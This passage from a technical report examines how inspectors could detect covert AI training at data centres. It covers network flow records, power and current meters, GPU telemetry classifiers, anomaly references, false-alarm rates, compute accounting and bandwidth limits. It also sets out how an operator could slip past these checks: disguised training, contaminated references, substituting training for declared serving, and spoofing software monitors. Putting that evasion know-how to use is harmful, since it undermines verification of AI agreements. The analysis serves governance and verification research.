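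LLMPrism first groups GPUs into jobs by putting any two that exchange data in the same group. The switches don't record traffic inside a server, so a job on 16 servers might appear as eight groups, each containing one GPU from every server. LLMPrism therefore uses the platform's map of GPU locations to merge groups that occupy exactly the same set of machines.

It then works out whether each pair of GPUs uses pipeline or data parallelism. Gaps between flows are short within a training step and longer between steps, so it finds the step boundaries with a statistical test for sudden changes in the gaps. Pipeline transfers within a step are small and all the same size, while the much larger gradient exchange usually splits into flows of several sizes. It therefore classifies pairs with only one flow size in a typical step as pipeline pairs and the rest as data-parallel pairs. Finally, it corrects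 mistakes using the fact that if GPU A shares gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group.

The end of each gradient exchange marks the end of a training step. LLMPrism uses this to reconstruct when each GPU was computing and when it was communicating.

| Test | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding jobs | 2,880 GPUs, one minute of records | 19 jobs, which the customers confirmed |
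| Classifying GPU pairs | Five jobs of 1,024 GPUs, one minute of records | 100% correct (96% without the final check) |
| Reconstructing step times | One job of 1,024 GPUs | Within 0.3% of the job's own logs |

These results are far better than any achieved with a shared power meter, and they separate jobs where the cadence tracker of Kimpson and colleagues detects only one rhythm. They also make it easier to estimate how much computation a job performed, because the verifier no longer has to infer the number of chips from power draw, although it still has to assume their utilization. Over 90 days, 1,024 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second could perform between 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 20% utilization and 4.0 × 10²⁴ at 50%.

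LLMPrism needed cooperation from the platform but not from its customers. The platform copied the packets at its own switches, collected the records and supplied the map of machines. At a monitored site, the operator under inspection would control all three steps and could leave flows out. A verifier would need its own network taps or some way to confirm that the records were complete. Comparing the records with byte counters might reveal missing flows, because their bytes would be unaccounted for, but only if the verifier could trust the counters.

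Jiang and colleagues also tested LLMPrism only on training. Its first stage would group any GPUs that exchange data, including those serving a model too large for one machine. Training's regular steps would probably distinguish it from chat traffic, but perhaps not from batch inference that runs in synchronized rounds. If the records included storage servers, one server shared by two jobs would merge them into one group. Moving GPUs from serving to training at night could cause a similar error, because a recording that spanned the change would link the old workload to the new one. Short recordings and a trusted list of GPU addresses would avoid most of these mistakes.

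### Small jobs under one switch

A few meters on the spine, which joins the whole cluster, would still miss training traffic between machines on the same rack switch. That traffic goes up to the switch and back down without reaching the spine, so low traffic on the spine doesn't rule out a training job confined to those machines.

Missing a job that fills one of Meta's 36-GPU racks would matter little, because at 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak, the job would take nearly nine years to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

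The blind spot is larger if the verifier measures only the spine, because the middle layer connects many racks before their traffic gets that far. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in 90 days takes about 1,290 of these GPUs, or 36 racks. Meta's 83,000 GPUs work out to about 4,150 per hall. If one hall's middle-layer switches connected all its racks, a job filling the hall could reach 10²⁵ operations in 28 days with no gradient traffic on the spine. (The layout is an assumption for the example, not a description of Meta's network.)

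Operators have good reasons to keep jobs this close together. *Data Center Challenges* describes "great efforts" to place communicating servers under the same rack switch, which kept most traffic off the higher layers. Operators still have this incentive when they run training jobs. *MonkeyTree* (2026) cites a report from Alibaba that congestion slowed up to 36.1% of jobs, and proposes moving a job's scattered workers closer together so that less traffic enters the wider network. Adopting such a system would make training harder to find at the spine, even if the operator had no intention of hiding it.

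Measuring at the rack switches removes most of the blind spot. Flow records from all of Meta's roughly 2,300 racks would capture any exchange between servers, including servers in the same rack. Counters on the server-facing ports would also register traffic within a rack, but counters on the uplinks would miss it. A job that fits inside a single machine would still produce no gradient traffic at any switch.

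### Large jobs on a busy spine

A job spread across the site has to use the shared links, but its traffic may be a small part of the total. For example, a 1,024-GPU job might train a model with 70 billion parameters, using 64 GPUs for each of 16 copies and taking four seconds per step. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of gradients is 140 gigabytes.

A common way to combine gradients is to pass pieces of them around a ring of copies. With c copies and gradients of size G, the total sent in each step is

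2(c − 1)G

For this job, that is 2 × 15 × 140, or 4,200 gigabytes. Each GPU sends about 4.1 gigabytes per step, and the job averages 8.4 terabits a second.

The traffic comes in bursts. Jiang and colleagues report typical average bandwidths of 100 to 180 gigabits a second for gradient flows. If each GPU sends at those rates, the exchange takes about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds of each four-second step.

If each of the 83,000 GPUs at a site like Meta's can send 800 gigabits a second, and the spine can carry a quarter of the combined total, the spine's capacity is 16,600 terabits a second. *MonkeyTree* uses the same 4:1 ratio for a 1,024-GPU test cluster.

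| Reading (arithmetic) | Job's traffic if all of it crosses the spine | Share of spine capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Average over five minutes | 8.4 Tb/s | 0.05% |
| During the exchange, at 100 Gb/s per GPU | 102 Tb/s | 0.6% |
| During the exchange, at 180 Gb/s per GPU | 184 Tb/s | 1.1% |

If other traffic fills 10% of the spine, a 0.5% change in that traffic is as large as the job's average traffic. Ordinary work could easily cause such a change. For example, loading 1,000 serving copies of the same 70-billion-parameter model from storage would move 140 terabytes, as much as the job sends in a little over two minutes. A verifier with only five-minute totals would be unlikely to detect the job.

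Readings taken several times a second would make the job stand out more, because its bursts would equal 6–11% of the other traffic. But a site this size has room for about 80 such jobs, and the lawful ones would produce bursts too. The job may also send less over the spine than the table assumes. If its copies were split evenly between two halls and the ring crossed between them only twice, an eighth of the traffic would use the spine.

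A dedicated back-end network like Meta's should keep most storage and web traffic off the links between GPUs, but serving that spreads one model across several machines would probably still use those links. To measure a job's full traffic, a verifier would have to add up the counters on all the spine links, since each carries only part of it.

Flow records remove the need to find a small change in a large total. The 1,024 GPUs would appear as a group that exchanges data every four seconds, however busy the other machines were. But flow records take up a lot of storage. Kandula and colleagues' logs came to about 11 gigabytes a day for each server, on a much slower network than a modern training cluster has. Minute-long samples like those LLMPrism used would need much less storage.

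### What encryption hides

Encrypting the contents of packets prevents a verifier from reading the gradients or the text of a prompt. It usually leaves the addresses, sizes and times visible, because the network needs the addresses to deliver the packets. LLMPrism relies only on these details and the map of machines, so encrypting the contents alone should not stop it from working.

Studies of chat services have found that network traffic can reveal information even when it is encrypted. *Whisper Leak* (2025) recorded encrypted traffic between a user and 28 commercial language models, and its classifiers used packet sizes and timing to infer whether a conversation was about a chosen sensitive topic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) describes earlier work that identified which model was answering from the timing of its output. In its own tests,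 rewording the prompts weakened this identification but didn't eliminate it. Both studies looked at traffic between users or software agents and a remote model, not at traffic between GPUs inside a data center.

If two neighboring switches encrypt everything on the cable between them, the encryption hides the addresses of the sending and receiving machines as well as the content. A verifier tapping that cable would learn only the amount and timing of the traffic, about as much as it would from a fast byte counter. To get flow records, it would need access to the packets before encryption or after decryption.

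The same findings give honest operators a reason to refuse to share detailed packet records. Records from the network that serves users could expose what those users are asking about, even though the verifier can't read the messages. Where a separate back-end network carries traffic between GPUs, its records would be less sensitive for users and more useful for finding training. They would still reveal how each customer divides its work among its machines, which Jiang and colleagues say customers prefer to keep private.

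## Training and serving on the same chips

Flow records can separate jobs that run on different chips, but not jobs that share chips. Kimpson distinguishes two ways of sharing. In time-sharing, a chip alternates between periods of serving users and periods of training. In co-location, both programs stay loaded, and the chip's driver (the software that controls it) switches between them.

Time-sharing and co-location differ mainly in how often the chip switches between workloads. In Kimpson's main time-sharing test, each stretch of training lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. Under co-location, an Nvidia GPU by default gives each program a short, fixed slice of time in turn. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) notes that computations from different programs never overlap in this mode, though the chip may copy data for one program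 while it computes for the other. *Berth* (2026), a paper on sharing GPUs between urgent and less urgent work, describes two other modes in which programs compute at the same time. One runs them side by side on the whole chip, and the other divides the chip into as many as seven partitions.

A verifier can separate workloads on different circuits by adding meters. This doesn't work when two jobs share a chip, because both draw current through the same supply cable, and a meter there or anywhere upstream measures their sum. Their network traffic also comes from the same machine, so a system that groups chips by which ones exchange data could merge the two jobs into one. If the jobs take turns on the chip, a verifier with a fast enough meter can still separate them by when they run, but this is impossible if they compute at the same moment.

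Shared chips can do a nontrivial amount of training. If 10,000 chips run at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and training gets a quarter of their time, it performs 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations over 90 days, close to the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

Operators also have ordinary commercial reasons to mix the two, since the spare capacity that a serving fleet keeps for busy moments is otherwise idle. *MOLT* (Lee, 2026) fills the unused memory of serving chips with fine-tuning that adjusts only a small number of parameters. In tests with models of 24 to 70 billion parameters, the system still met its response-time targets for at least 99.7% of requests. *DeltaServe* (2026) describes a similar system that cuts back fine-tuning sharply when user demand peaks. A verifier who finds training on a serving chip may therefore have found a cost-saving measure. The fine-tuning shrinks as serving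 grows, so the chip's total power may change less than either job's share of it.

### Dividing one chip's power among its users

Cloud companies want to divide a chip's power use among workloads for billing and carbon reports. On a partitioned Nvidia GPU, the monitoring software reports how busy each partition is but gives power only for the whole chip. Vamja, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, looked for a way to split that figure among the partitions of an A100.

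One method divides a chip's idle power among jobs by partition size. The chip draws about 85 watts when idle, so if one job has two slices of the chip and another has three, the first is assigned 34 watts and the second 51. A statistical model then predicts how much power each partition draws above idle, based on its activity. In one test with two language models serving at once, the sum of these predictions was off by about 40% on average. The method then scales the predictions to match the measured power above idle. If the model predicts 120 and 160 watts but the chip is drawing 200 watts above idle, the two jobs are assigned about 86 and 114 watts.

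Scaling guarantees that the estimates add up to the correct total, but the split between jobs can still be wrong. Vamja and colleagues acknowledge that there are no true values to compare the split with, so they check it indirectly by keeping one job steady while another starts or stops. With their first model, the steady job's estimated power changed when the other job started. A model fitted to the running jobs, with separate activity measurements for each partition, gave steadier results. Both models need activity measurements, which at a monitored site come from the operator's hardware and software.

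Even with perfect measurements, the share of a chip's power attributed to each workload depends on the rule used to divide it. When Vamja and colleagues ran two kinds of arithmetic together on one chip, it drew much less power than their models of each kind alone predicted. *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs* (2026) reports that once four of a chip's seven slices were busy, work on the other three added a negligible amount to its power. The chip's 250-watt limit may partly explain this. Suppose serving uses four slices, training uses three and the chip draws 250 watts. Dividing by the number of slices assigns 107 watts to training, while dividing by the power that training adds assigns it almost nothing. The chip's power reading would also barely rise when training began.

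Researchers have come closer to measuring how much energy each user request uses when a chip processes several together. *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving* (2026) applies the Shapley rule, which can also divide a site's overhead among its tenants. The researchers ran the requests in every combination and measured the energy each combination used, for a total of 40,800 runs. The common method, which divides energy according to how much text each request involves, assigned roughly a quarter of the energy to the wrong requests.

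*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) explains how Shapley shares can be calculated without running every combination of requests. Each inference step uses some shared energy, mostly to read the model's parameters from memory, plus some for each request. If the shared energy is 8 joules and two requests add 1 and 3 joules, the Shapley rule splits the shared energy equally, so the requests are assigned 5 and 7 joules. The calculation still requires the operator's records of which requests were in each step. A verifier could not measure a covert job this way, because the job would be missing from those records.

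The chip's own power readings can also miss brief activity. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that the readings are one-second averages and cannot resolve short phases of work. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) cites a finding that Nvidia's standard monitoring tool samples power during only about a quarter of a program's running time. These problems matter to a verifier looking for short stretches of training, though they matter little for a monthly bill.

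### Recognizing training from the chip's own counters

A verifier may not need to divide the power between workloads if it can tell from the chip's behavior that training is taking place. One approach is to fit a classifier to examples of training and other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and traffic to the host computer.

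Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Using 30 seconds of readings at a time, it classified 98.2% of cases correctly, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%.

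That false-alarm rate is high for continuous monitoring. With a reading every half-minute, or 120 an hour, a chip doing only lawful work would set off nearly four false alarms an hour if each reading counted separately. The mistakes may be concentrated in a few kinds of work, so some chips could have far more and others almost none.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and refitting the classifier to catch it, which produced 20 families of disguise. The classifier recognized every case of a disguise once it had been given examples. They also tested it on unfamiliar disguises by leaving out one family at a time, and its accuracy on the missing family averaged 92.2%. It caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several GPUs together, but only 59% in one single-GPU family and 42.6% in the hardest family. The hardest family dilutes small training updates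 with inference and assumes an evader who has studied an earlier version of the classifier.

The multi-GPU result is encouraging, since a run large enough to matter needs many chips. But the tests used at most eight GPUs, all in one machine. They also did not include serving many users at once, which Rahman and Tajdari list as a gap. A chip that serves the public and trains in its idle time would have to serve many users at once.

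One argument is that measuring energy use will always give the verifier an advantage. For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much computing as inference, because training also has to calculate corrections to the model, which takes twice as much computing as running it. This difference helps less on a shared chip, because the verifier would first have to know how much text the chip had processed for users.

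The larger problem is that the readings may not be trustworthy. The method assumes that nobody can alter the counters or replace their output, and Rahman and Tajdari say that only new hardware protections could guarantee this against an operator who owns the chips. Without them, the operator could report readings from a day when it had nothing to hide. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a possible fallback for when the counters can't be trusted, which is to infer how busy a chip is from changes in the timing of computations and memory access.

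An independent meter can also detect activity that the counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari also measured power at the wall socket for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. The computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported during ordinary AI and scientific work, and 180 to 230 watts more during four of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy.

### Recognizing training from the supply cable

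In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cable of an H200 instead of using the counters, and took about 10 million readings a second. They recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, running each one ten times on inference and ten times on each of three kinds of training. Another 250 recordings covered 24 kinds of non-AI computing and an idle chip, for a total of 930 five-second recordings.

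Their classifier uses only the pattern of the current the chip draws, not the amount. It was 97% accurate on models it had not been fitted on. Very fast sampling mattered little, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second instead of 10 million.

The clearest sign of training is the optimizer update, a step that applies corrections to the model and doesn't occur in inference. Moving data limits the chip's speed during this step, so the current drops briefly.

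In a further 680 recordings, Gargiulo and Kulp disguised the training using four methods. They tested the classifier on each method after fitting it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training for three of the methods. For the fourth, which is close to Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case, detection varied between 48% and 88%. Adding a separate test for the brief drop in current raised this to at least 98%. They set that test's threshold so that none of their ordinary recordings of inference or non-AI work would trigger it, but when they repeated the exercise with held-out recordings, some of those did.

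Every training recording contained at least one complete update, and the inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, not the generation of answers. Both choices make the comparison cleaner than it would be on a working server. For example, a five-second recording of a large training run with eight-second steps would often contain no update.

### Noticing a departure from declared work

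A verifier can instead compare the chip's activity with a reference recording of its declared work and raise an alarm when the two differ. The verifier then needs no examples of hidden training and does not have to guess how an operator might disguise it.

A reference can describe training instead. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, fitted a model only to power readings from a GPU training Llama language models. Training Qwen models, a different family, produced readings close to this reference. Inference and image-model training were further away, and training BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. This method could help confirm that a declared training run is what the operator claims. It is less useful for finding a covert job, which only has to stay far enough from the reference to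 pass as something else.

Kimpson's reference data covers generating text, reading prompts and idling. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random. A recording unlike the others ends up alone after a few splits, so it gets a high score. Every second, the monitor scores the last five seconds of current, and the alarm starts when three of five successive scores are above the threshold.

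Kimpson hid 192 time-shared training episodes inside declared text generation, and the monitor caught all 188 that were complete. An alarm was already on when training began in 47 of those 188, so the median delay of 3.0 seconds comes from the other 141. The monitor still caught all 188 with stricter and looser thresholds.

The evidence for co-location is more limited. It consists of three recordings, totaling about 43 minutes, in which training got 25%, 50% or 75% of the chip's time. Every five-second window scored above the threshold of 0.629. But the lowest score was 0.658, in the recording with equal shares, and a few windows of ordinary text generation scored higher. The test day included no co-located training, so how quickly the monitor would react to it is unknown.

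Work other than training can also cause a departure. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared scientific and other non-AI work, which scored about as high as training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself show a violation.

He also ran Gargiulo and Kulp's method on his own recordings, which gives the most direct comparison of the two approaches. The last column is for the co-located recording with equal shares.

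| Detector | Declared prompt reading flagged | Co-located training flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp's data, ordinary recordings only | 2.4% | 0% |
| The same, with disguised training added | 100% | 100% |
| Kimpson's classifier, fitted on the monitored chip | 4% | 100% |
| Kimpson's reference check | 0.6% | 100% |

The classifiers fitted to someone else's recordings either missed the hidden training or flagged all of the lawful prompt reading, and a verifier would have had no way of knowing in advance which it would be. It would be wrong to conclude that recognizing training is the weaker approach, however. Kimpson's own classifier caught the same 188 episodes as the reference check. What it had in common with the reference check was recordings of declared work from the monitored chip, and these probably made most of the difference. (The prompt-reading figures in the last two rows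 flatter both detectors, because those recordings were also among the ones used to fit them.)

All of this work used a model with 168 million parameters, about a twenty-fourth the size of the smallest model Gargiulo and Kulp tested. A model this small completes many training steps in a five-second window. Kimpson counts a window as training only if it contains a complete step, and he leaves partial steps out of the window-by-window detection rates, so a run with eight-second steps would have no windows to count. He also tested only one model on one chip, with a fixed set of disguises that did not adapt to the monitor.

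### When the reference is wrong

If the reference leaves out a kind of work, the alarm goes off whenever the operator does that work, because it looks unfamiliar. The verifier can then tell that something needs correcting. This is why Kimpson's alarm stayed on through nearly all of the idle time when the reference did not include idling.

A contaminated reference is more dangerous because the failure can go unnoticed. Kimpson uses one set of recordings to fit the model and a separate set to choose the threshold. If the first set contains training workloads, the model learns to treat them as normal. If the second set contains them, the threshold rises until training no longer exceeds it. Either way, the monitor raises no more alarms on declared work than before, but it also stops flagging hidden training.

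An honest mistake can have the same effect. If a lawful workload is missing from the first set but present in the second, it gets high scores and raises the threshold. This happened with idling in the arrangement that missed all 188 episodes, although nobody had put any training into the reference.

A verifier can test a monitor by running some known training and checking that the alarm goes off, but the trial has to resemble the kind of hidden work the verifier is worried about. In Kimpson's data, a working monitor flagged all of the known training and the one blinded by the idling mistake flagged 0.17%, so a single trial would have exposed the faulty monitor. Smaller faults are harder to find this way, because ordinary training is very different from declared work and easy to notice. A slightly contaminated monitor still caught nearly all of the ordinary training while missing training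 that ran alongside inference.

The verifier must also ensure that the chip does only declared work during the reference recording. Kimpson describes a similar problem in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors may compare a warhead with a template but first need proof that the template is a real warhead. The reference must also cover several days, because a reference recorded in a single session matched recordings from other days poorly.

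Better recording can't solve one problem at sites that openly mix training and serving. If an agreement allows an operator to fine-tune models on its serving chips, as Lee's system does, the fine-tuning belongs in the reference, and a covert job of the same kind would then match it. In Kimpson's tests, including full fine-tuning in the reference hid other full fine-tuning, while a lighter kind still set off the alarm. The monitor might therefore detect a different kind of training, but it could not measure how much of the permitted kind was taking place.

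### One false alarm on 100,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work is tolerable for a single chip. At the same rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or more than 270,000 a day, which is too many for any inspectorate to investigate individually.

The figure of 11,000 is very uncertain because it comes from a single event. If false alarms occur independently and at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.025 to 5.6 alarms per 8.8 hours, a factor of about 220. An average of 5.6 would give a 2.5% chance of seeing no more than one alarm in that time, and an average of 0.025 would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one.

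The chip was also idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours of observation and generated text for only 28 minutes. The one alarm came while the chip was idle. None came during text generation, but that period was so short that Kimpson's 95% upper limit on the alarm rate is 6.3 an hour. The test day included no declared prompt reading.

| Assumed rate (arithmetic) | Alarms per chip per hour | On 100,000 chips, per hour | On 100,000 chips, in ten seconds |
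|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.003 | 290 | 0.8 |
| One in 8.8 hours | 0.11 | 11,000 | 32 |
| High end of the range | 0.63 | 63,000 | 180 |
| Upper limit for text generation | 6.3 | 630,000 | 1,750 |

To limit false alarms to one a day across the fleet, a monitor could raise only one per 2.4 million chip-hours. To show that a monitor met that rate, a verifier would need about 7.2 million chip-hours of declared work without an alarm. That would take more than 800 years on one chip, or three days on all 100,000, provided the verifier knew that none of them was training.

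Combining alarms across chips is far more practical. A training job that matters uses thousands of chips, so the verifier can ignore isolated alarms. On the assumptions used for the 10,000 shared chips, reaching 10²⁵ operations in 90 days takes about 3,200 chips working full time, or nearly 13,000 if training gets a quarter of each chip's time. The chips in a run also train in sync, so if the monitor reacted as quickly as it did in Kimpson's test, thousands of alarms would start within seconds of each other, compared with a background of about 32 alarms in ten seconds. Even if the background were 1,750 alarms, the upper limit for text generation, 13,000 more would stand out clearly.

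A fleet would also soon provide a better estimate of the rate, because an hour with 11,000 alarms is enough to estimate the average to within about 2%. If a covert job was already running, the average would include its alarms, so the verifier should also look for groups of chips that stay in alarm much longer or more often than the rest. Flow records could then show whether those chips were exchanging data with one another.

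The calculation assumes that chips that are only serving raise false alarms independently, which probably won't always be true. An update to the serving software could reach 13,000 chips in the same minute and make them all depart from their references. A surge in demand or a hot afternoon might do the same on a smaller scale. These events would look much like the start of a training run, and a stricter count would not remove them. Kimpson's data come from a single chip, so they can't show how often such events would happen.

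## Finer meters, declarations and audits of computing use

Attribution is easier when fewer workloads share a reading. A verifier can arrange this by metering smaller parts of a site, and it can ask for declarations that explain more of what each meter shows. Both shrink the residual. For any metered zone,

residual = metered power − expected overhead − expected draw of declared workloads

A faulty meter or reference recording can raise the residual just as a covert job can, so a residual of 1 megawatt gives the verifier a reason to ask questions but does not prove a violation.

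### A 1-megawatt job in smaller zones

Suppose a 100-megawatt site has ten halls of 10 megawatts, each with ten rows of 1 megawatt. A covert job of 1 megawatt, or about 700 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, would fill one row. If each meter may be off by up to 0.5% in either direction, the verifier can be sure of noticing only a job that draws at least 1% of the zone's power, twice the maximum error, however long it watches.

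| Zone | Job's share if it sits in one row | Job's share if spread evenly | Smallest job the verifier can be sure of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site, 100 MW | 1% | 1% | 1 MW |
| Hall, 10 MW | 10% | 1% | 100 kW |
| Row, 1 MW | 100% | 1% | 10 kW |

Row meters would make the job obvious if it stayed in one row. If the operator spread the job across all 100 rows, with seven chips in each, it would be at the edge of what the verifier can notice at every level. Row meters would still help if their errors were unrelated, because the verifier could add up the residuals from all the rows. If each row's error had a standard deviation of 5 kilowatts, the error in the sum would have a standard deviation of only 50 kilowatts, a twentieth of the job's power. But if the verifier used the same faulty reference for every row, the sum would be no better than the site meter.

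Spreading the job also changes its network traffic. With only seven chips in each row, fewer than a standard server holds, almost all traffic between the job's servers has to leave the row. If each copy of the model needs 64 chips, a single copy extends over ten rows, and intermediate results cross the wider network along with the gradients. A verifier could then identify the job from flow records despite its small share of the power. If the verifier has both row meters and flow records, any arrangement of the job will stand out in at least one of them.

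Readings from meters at different levels can also be checked against each other. Mughees and colleagues put losses in site distribution at 2–3%, so when the site feed reads 100 megawatts, the hall meters should add up to 97–98 megawatts. A total of 96 would suggest a faulty meter or a cable that bypasses the hall meters. But a covert 1-megawatt room on its own cable could go unnoticed. If true losses were 2%, it would lower the halls' total from 98 to 97 megawatts, which is still within the expected range.

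All of this depends on several premises.

| Premise | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Meters cover all the power entering a zone | Inspection of the wiring, and seals on it | A cable from a neighboring zone |
| The verifier knows what each zone should be running | Declarations that keep up with the scheduler | Jobs that move at night or after a breakdown |
| The expected draw is right | Recent reference recordings of every declared workload | A software update that changes many rows in the same direction |
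| Covert work adds to the total | Declared work that really ran as stated | Training that takes the place of declared serving |

Substitution is the most serious problem because smaller metering zones do not help detect it. If the operator declares 1 megawatt of serving in a row and runs 1 megawatt of training there instead, the residual is zero, so the verifier needs other evidence about what ran.

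### Halls with one permitted purpose

An operator could reserve separate halls for serving, training and ordinary cloud computing. Any training in the serving hall would then be a violation, so the verifier would only need to detect it, not determine who ran it. In the cloud hall, an inspector could check that the racks contain no accelerators. Attribution would remain a problem in the training hall, where an undeclared run could share the meter with declared ones.

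*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a version of this for whole facilities. Inspectors would visit sites, count chips and install cameras, then exclude from further monitoring any site that could not support a large training run. The verifier would have to trust its inspectors and cameras, but would not need the operator's account of what the excluded sites were doing.

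Scher and Thiergart also describe how several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could undermine the exclusions by cooperating on one run. With the older chip at 40% use, one such site would need 579 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, but ten would need 58 if they lost no speed by working together. They conclude that a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

Separate halls would also cost the operator money. In one of Vercellino and colleagues' simulations, a serving hall runs at 60% of capacity on average. With separate halls, the operator could no longer fill the idle 40% with training at night. A compromise would let the operator switch a whole hall from serving to training at declared times. The verifier would then need a reference for each use and would have to check that the hall switched back. Nobody appears to have tried this at a working site.

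### Re-running part of the declared work

Scher and Thiergart also describe "compute accounting", which tests the declarations themselves. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks entries in it. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour) are too few for a violation. The 100-megawatt site has about 71,400 chips, which supply 154 million chip-hours in 90 days. Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes 6.9 million chip-hours, or 4.5% of that total, so the verifier would have to confirm more than 95% of the register.

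It could do that by sampling. If a fraction f of the declared chip-hours is false and the verifier re-runs n samples, chosen at random in proportion to chip-hours, the chance of picking at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 4.5% of the register is false, a verifier who checks 66 samples has a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. The 1-megawatt job would make up 1% of the register, so the verifier would need 299 samples for the same chance. Both samples are small compared with 154 million chip-hours.

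The formula assumes that a re-run always exposes a false entry, but a re-run may miss one. Baker and colleagues list recognizing code and data designed to pass a partial re-run as an open problem. An operator could also declare real work but exaggerate how long it took. If it reported 20% utilization for a job that ran at 40%, half of the declared chip-hours would be free for something else, and the re-run would still reproduce the right result. To catch this, the verifier would have to estimate how efficiently the work could have run and how much power it should have drawn, which Baker and colleagues also consider unsolved.

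A second check in Baker and colleagues' scheme uses power meters to test whether all the declared work adds up to the site's expected total. The check doesn't require splitting that total by workload, but the limits on converting energy to operations still apply.

The re-runs would have to happen somewhere both sides trust, because the verifier's computers would handle the operator's models and data. Scher and Thiergart call such infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues propose building small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Scher and Thiergart say more physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Both reports are paper studies based on existing literature and conversations with experts. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around these methods until much more research is done.

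Workload signatures could reduce re-runs by classifying a chip's work from measurements such as power. Scher and Thiergart thought this would be difficult against a determined state. They thought it would be more feasible if the operator briefly gave the verifier access to its code, because the verifier could then record real workloads with correct labels. Kimpson's reference recordings on one chip are a limited form of this idea, and his results show how much the method depends on the recordings being made honestly.

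### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

A verifier could also try to make large training runs impractical by limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything else. That connection would be enough for prompts and answers but far too slow for gradients.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the network traffic from training and serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients is 1.34 terabytes, so with a training step every ten seconds, each node would have to send about 134 gigabytes a second and receive as much. A serving node of 72 GPUs that produces 10,000 tokens a second per GPU would send about 1.4 megabytes a second, nearly 100,000 times less.

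They tested the idea on two Azure servers, each with two A100s. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, supervised the project, so the test is not an independent check on his earlier proposal.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Training two language models (8 and 3.7 billion parameters) | 2–3 GB a second |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 0.15–0.2 GB a second |
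| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 MB a second |
| Generating text | About 0.01 MB a second |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a threshold of 1 megabyte a second, with another alarm at 2 gigabytes in an hour. All the serving workloads stayed below 1 megabyte a second once their models had loaded, and all the training exceeded it. Loading a model also exceeds the limit, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest permitting rare bursts or passing new models through a server that the verifier trusts.

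The low-communication run used DiLoCo, a published method in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally. DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the run still set off the alarm. An enforced limit, which slows traffic instead of reporting it, would have affected this run less than the ordinary one. At 1 megabyte a second, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take 116 days to send, and DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours. The ordinary run lasted about an hour and a half, judging by its traffic. If the DiLoCo run took about as long, the limit would have slowed it roughly 20-fold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin hope for slowdowns of around 100-fold and regard further progress in low-communication methods as the main threat to the approach.

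The right limit also depends on the number of GPUs in the group. They estimate that a 72-GPU serving node needs 1.4 megabytes a second for text alone, which is above the threshold that worked for four GPUs. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the company Lucid Computing, sets the limit per GPU instead. It aims only to make it too expensive to train a new model at least ten times the size of today's largest, not to prevent all training.

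Training inside a group would remain possible, but 128 of the older chips would take more than six years to reach 10²⁵ operations, and 128 GB200s would take about two and a half years. Reinforcement learning is a greater concern. It improves a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts, so most of the computing is inference, which the limits permit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether their limits would stop reinforcement learning or training that changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters. An agreement meant to restrict either would need another form of verification.

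Their prototype also requires the verifier to trust the operator completely, because the monitoring software runs on the operator's machines and is, in their words, "trivially spoofable". They point to a parallel project by Amodo that enforces limits with separate network processors. That design would be a better basis for inspections if the verifier could secure the processors and confirm that no other cable connects the groups.

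### A sealed record of everything that leaves

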